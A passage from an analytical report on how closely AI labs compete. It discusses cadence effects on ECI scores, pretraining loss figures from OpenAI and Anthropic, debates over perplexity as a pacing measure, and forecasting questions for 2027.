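| A lab's research speeds up | It releases more often and scores higher | Track its internal models, if it publishes their scores |
| New chips or published methods | Many labs improve at once | Subtract the change at labs with the same cadence |
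| A rival's launch prompts a release | Releases come when gaps are unusually wide | Use delays with outside causes |
| Higher effort settings | The score rises without a better model | Compare at equal cost |
| New versions of the tests | The gap moves around a launch | Score all models on one version |

Even a perfect design would need far more data than exists. The cadence formula predicts that a lab moving from a release every two months to one every month would gain 0.6 ECI points. Suppose its average gap also varies by about 3 points between cycles for other reasons, which is plausible because real releases are so uneven. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would then require about 390 cycles before the change and 390 after. A move from six months to one month should gain 2.9 points, which would take only about 17 cycles on each side to detect, but the 17 six-month cycles before the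 change would last more than eight years.

#### Delays with outside causes

A delay is most informative when it is unrelated to the progress of the lab or its rivals. The US government's June 2026 order, which took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, nearly meets this condition. But 18 days of normal progress adds only 0.7 ECI points, and the order did not stop Anthropic's research.

A longer delay began in late November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If the release slips by six weeks as well, Anthropic's position should fall by about 1.6 points at the ECI's usual pace, or by 3.3 at the 29 points a year that METR measured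 inside the company. If it doesn't fall, copying from rivals or work done during the delay may have made up the loss.

This is still not a clean experiment, because a lab can more easily wait when it has a strong model in reserve, and Anthropic had one. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra has the same problem. Such cases can rule out large effects but not measure small ones.

### Perplexity as a different yardstick

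Release dates, effort settings and the choice of tests complicate comparisons of released models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity avoids most of these problems.

A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

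$$
L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^L
$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity is better. Labs measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well.

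OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The ECI has not accelerated nearly as much, so a drop in loss does not convert to a fixed number of ECI points.

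#### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits on AI. 机器之心 gives the numbers, including scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's internal ECI |
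|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. The loss of 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra therefore doesn't mean that it is behind Fable 5.2.

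The curves can still be used to estimate how far each lab's public models trail its internal ones. In November, OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, or about 2.2 months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. Anthropic's best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the company's index, or about 2.9 months at 29 points a year. These figures are rough and use different measures, but they suggest that neither lab was holding back much more than the other. A large hidden lead is therefore unlikely to explain the close public scores in November.

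Anthropic's index puts Fable 5.2 three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, while Epoch AI's public index had them level. The indexes may differ partly because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one.

#### Objections to perplexity

Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scores only 137. In Anthropic's own table, its August internal model and Fable 5.2 have almost the same loss, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher.

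Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and the perplexity of the model it was built on. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open-weight scores rose overall. Two labs could therefore tie on perplexity while one was about seven ECI points ahead because its later training was a year more advanced. The closed labs may differ, since they do far more reinforcement learning.

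Kaplan also warns that labs could distort the measure. If regulators or agreements used perplexity to cap progress, a lab could make its loss look worse by changing the last phase of pretraining or by training partly on something other than the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the lab would lose little by doing this. Labs competing for first place would instead be tempted to train on text that resembles the test. Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining could push labs toward heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier, but this matters for policy rather than for measuring a tie.

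*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for testing all the labs' models. The set should contain only text written after the models' training data ends, and the test should measure loss per character or byte, because labs split text into tokens differently. Ivanov took similar precautions and found that code and web text gave much the same result, so the exact choice of text may matter little. A shared test would show whether the labs are level in pretraining, regardless of when they release models. It should be used alongside the ECI.

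### Three questions for 2027

To forecast whether the tie will last, people must define a tie before they know the outcome. The three forecasts below use Epoch AI's public scores and count only released models. To settle disputes over refits, each uses the scores published one month after its closing date.

| Question | Closing date | Threshold | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the second-best lab be close to the best? | 31 December 2027 | Within 3.5 ECI points | True on about 90% of days in the year to 16 June 2026 |
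| Will different labs take turns in first place? | 31 December 2027 | At least two changes of lab during 2027, each lasting 14 days or more | Five changes in 726 days, which implies about a 70% chance |
| Will open-weight models be far behind? | 30 June 2027 | Best downloadable model more than 10 ECI points behind | True on no day from 1 January to 16 June 2026 |

For the first question, the exception was the 35 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, when that model led Anthropic's best public one by about five points. A forecast of perhaps 80%, slightly below the base rate, seems right because faster research widens score gaps even if no lab falls further behind in time.

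The 70% base rate for changes of leader assumes that these changes occur randomly at the same average rate as before. It is the least reliable of the three base rates because refits of the index have already erased or moved some of the five changes.

A forecast of about 50% is reasonable for the open-weight question, even though the base rate is zero. The largest gap in early 2026 was 9.9 points, just under the threshold. A six-month lag produces a gap of about 7 points if the top score rises by 14 points a year, and about 14 points if it rises by 29. The answer will therefore help show whether the acceleration METR found inside Anthropic is also visible in the public rankings.
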